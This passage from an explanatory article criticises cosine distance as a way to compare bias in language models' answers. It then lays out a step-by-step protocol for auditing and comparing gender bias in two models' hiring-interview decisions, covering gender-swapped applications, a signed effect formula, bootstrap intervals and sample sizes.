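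Jeong and colleagues also measured the cosine distance between models' answer counts, but this measure can make opposite biases look alike. Suppose two models each answer "unknown" to 90 of 100 questions. One gives 9 stereotyped answers and 1 anti-stereotyped answer, and the other gives 1 stereotyped answer and 9 anti-stereotyped answers. The cosine distance between their counts is only 0.008, but it rises to 0.78 when the "unknown" answers are excluded.

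Comparing models' answers avoids the problems with tokens, normalisation and surrogates, but it doesn't show which words in a prompt caused a difference. Multiple-choice questions about stereotypes may also be a poor guide to how a model assesses job applications. Jeong and colleagues describe their comparisons between companies as observational, because the models differ in architecture, data and training. The results therefore can't explain why Gemma behaves differently from GPT, though a buyer may not need to know the reason.

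### A protocol for comparing two models

For a decision such as whether to interview an applicant, an auditor could combine the best parts of these approaches:

1. Collect 200 applications, half from women and half from men, and use the same texts for both models. Choose the outcome and its scale in advance.
2. Write a gender-swapped version and three harmless rewordings of each application, changing about as many words in each. Have people check that the rewordings keep the meaning. Both models should get the same texts, as in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), which gave 23 models the same reworded questions. If the tokenizers are public, check that the edits are also similar in size for each model.
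3. Record the model versions, providers and settings. If the temperatures can't be matched, the results apply only to the models as their providers offer them.
4. Ask for a clear "yes" or "no", and collect 20 answers to each version. Mix the queries to the two models over the same period, in case a provider changes something.
5. Count refusals separately, and compare the refusal rates for women and men.
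6. Calculate a signed effect for each application and model.
7. Subtract one model's effect from the other's for each application, and calculate the average difference with an uncertainty interval.

The signed effect in step 6 is:

effect of being female = d × [P(yes | swapped version) − average P(yes | reworded versions)]

As in the signed regression, d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, so any general effect of swapped text cancels out on average. A negative result means the model disadvantages women.

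The auditor can compute the interval with a bootstrap like the one Yang and colleagues use, taking the middle 95% of the average differences from 1,000 random draws. Each draw should keep both models' results for an application together.

Suppose the average effect of gender is −3 percentage points in Model A and −1 in Model B. If both models say "yes" about half the time, random sampling alone gives each effect a margin of error of about 1.8 points. Tested separately, only Model A has a statistically significant bias. But the difference between the models is 2 points, with a margin of about 2.5, so we can't conclude that Model A is more biased. The real margin would probably be wider because the effect of gender varies between applications.

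This takes 16,000 queries per model. Also measuring an unsigned distance, to detect effects that cancel out on average, would take another 4,000 queries for the original applications.

If one model proves more biased, attribution can help explain why. For example, scoring an employment gap in the male and female versions of a prompt would show whether the gap counts more heavily against women in that model's answers. This doesn't require comparing raw scores between models.
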